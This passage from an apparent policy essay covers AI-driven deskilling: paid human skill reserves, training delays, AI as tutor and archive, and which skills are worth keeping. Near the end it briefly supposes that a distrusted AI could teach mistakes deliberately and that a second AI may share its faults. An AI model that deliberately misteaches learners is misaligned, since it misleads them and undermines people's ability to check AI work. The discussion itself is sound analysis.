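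Less precise advice is the hardest remedy to imagine at a global scale, because developers and countries compete. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) adds that other policies to reduce individual reliance on AI may work. Kallel and El Louadi point out that several professions already restrict how people may give advice, so a single sector could limit AI advice without a treaty. They also mention warnings modelled on medicine labels. Warnings are far easier to adopt than a cap on precision, but nothing in the model suggests they would change people's effort enough.

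The case for a paid reserve rests on the training delay. Suppose an organisation needs 100 units of unaided capability, loses a tenth of whatever it has each year, and gets nothing from new training for four years. Gan and Gan show that it must begin an interruption with

100/0.9³ = 137 units

because anyone it starts training when the AI fails arrives too late for the first four years of decisions. A promise to retrain staff is worth nothing during that time. Less is enough if trainees are already on their way, or if doing the work unaided during the interruption keeps people in practice.

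Organisations are unlikely to hold such a reserve by themselves. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration, an organisation with a very good AI checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, so it gains little by keeping its staff in practice. When the checker fails, they catch only 21.5%. An organisation with a weaker checker keeps its staff in practice, and they catch 75% unaided. Requiring the first organisation to be able to catch half of all errors unaided adds about 15% to its costs of errors and upkeep. These figures are simulated, but they show why a reserve probably needs a rule or a public budget. The organisation in the example already bears the full cost of its errors, and one that bears less would keep even less skill.

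A reserve can also be too small to last. In the depensatory profession, a reserve of 100 people under contract to work without AI would shrink by 2.25% a year even if none of them left because of AI, since they are too few to train their own replacements. Whoever funds the reserve must therefore also fund a school to train new members.

Periodic rebuilding, as at the shrine at Ise, combines practice, teaching and a test that nobody can fake, because the new building has to stand. If careers last 25 years, rebuilding every 30 years instead of every 20 would leave no working builder who had done it before. Software firms could periodically build a small system without AI, and hospitals could periodically run a ward without it, but both would probably need much shorter intervals, since some of their skills fade within months.

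### AI as teacher and archive

All of this may be too pessimistic about the fourth premise, because AI could make lost skills much easier to recover. It can explain a subject at any hour, adapt to each learner and set unlimited exercises. It can also record experts at work and later answer questions about what they did, which a film or a manual can't. If AI let each remaining practitioner supervise three novices instead of one, a profession reduced to 100 members would pass 1,000 within ten years instead of nearly twenty.

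If AI did the teaching, the depensatory profession could behave like the gradual one, which has no critical number. There would then be no deadline for correction and little reason to pay for reserves now.

The evidence so far, including the trial of an AI tutor that gave hints, shows that AI need not damage learning, but not that people relearn faster with it or that it can replace the last human teacher in a field. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompts people to think about what they hand over to an AI. The feedback helped reduce how often they took answers from the AI, but on an unaided test they did only about as well as people who had never had the AI.

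*Cognitive Debt* (2026) builds the optimistic view into its model by not counting AI as a substitute when it is used only as a tutor, a verifier or a source of feedback. The distinction is sensible, but in practice the same program usually serves as both tutor and substitute, and a tired trainee can ask it for the answer. An AI that can teach a job well can often do it well too. Better teaching makes it possible for people to return to unaided work but doesn't give them a reason to, which is why doubling the speed of relearning reduced the top-up so little.

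An archive can hold only what people knew to record. The workers who made Fogbank did not know that their process depended on an impurity, so they could not have told an AI about it. An AI might still have helped later chemists find the impurity sooner, so an archive and an AI teacher are better together than either alone.

### Skills that nobody misses

Some losses don't need correcting. Airlines have flown without flight engineers for decades, and few people want them back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to hand over control to something better could be a grave mistake. Patients may also get worse care whenever a doctor practises without a superior AI.

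This is a good argument against preserving every skill, but it depends on the AI being aligned, and somebody has to be able to check that. The skills worth keeping therefore include those people need to judge AI's work, even if they no longer need them to do the work. Gan and Gan narrow the list further by arguing that a human reserve can be small or zero if the organisation can safely delay the decision, suspend the service or use a second, independent check. Accepting more false alarms also helps. In their illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 21.5% of errors unaided if it lets staff wrongly flag 5% of good work, and 50.6% if it lets them wrongly flag 20%.

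Preserving every skill would sacrifice a lot of output, and the loss grows as AI improves. If AI-assisted work is worth five times an expert's unaided work, moving a tenth of a profession to unaided work lowers its output by 8%, compared with about 3% if AI-assisted work is worth 1.5 times as much. The loss can never exceed a tenth, however good the AI becomes. That seems a reasonable sacrifice for insurance in a few fields where people can't wait for others to be trained, such as emergency surgery or running a power grid, but not for marketing copy.

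### When the AI itself has failed

AI could most plausibly teach people their old skills again when it is still working and people simply want to take the work back. They would need those skills more urgently if the AI became unavailable, but then it could not teach them. Offline copies of the AI, along with recordings and textbooks, would help in a long outage or a dispute with a supplier, provided that somebody had stored them and kept machines to run them on. They would help less if the model had been faulty from the start.

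An AI that still works but that people no longer trust is harder to deal with. It could teach mistakes along with the skill, by accident or otherwise, and a beginner has no way to tell. A second AI may not be an independent check, because both could rely on the same incorrect reference material, as Gan and Gan note of human reviewers. In programming and mathematics, learners can test what the suspect AI teaches by running the code or checking the proof. In medicine or law, where such tests are slow, they would need human teachers whose skill didn't come from that AI, and those teachers would have to be already practicing when the fault was discovered.
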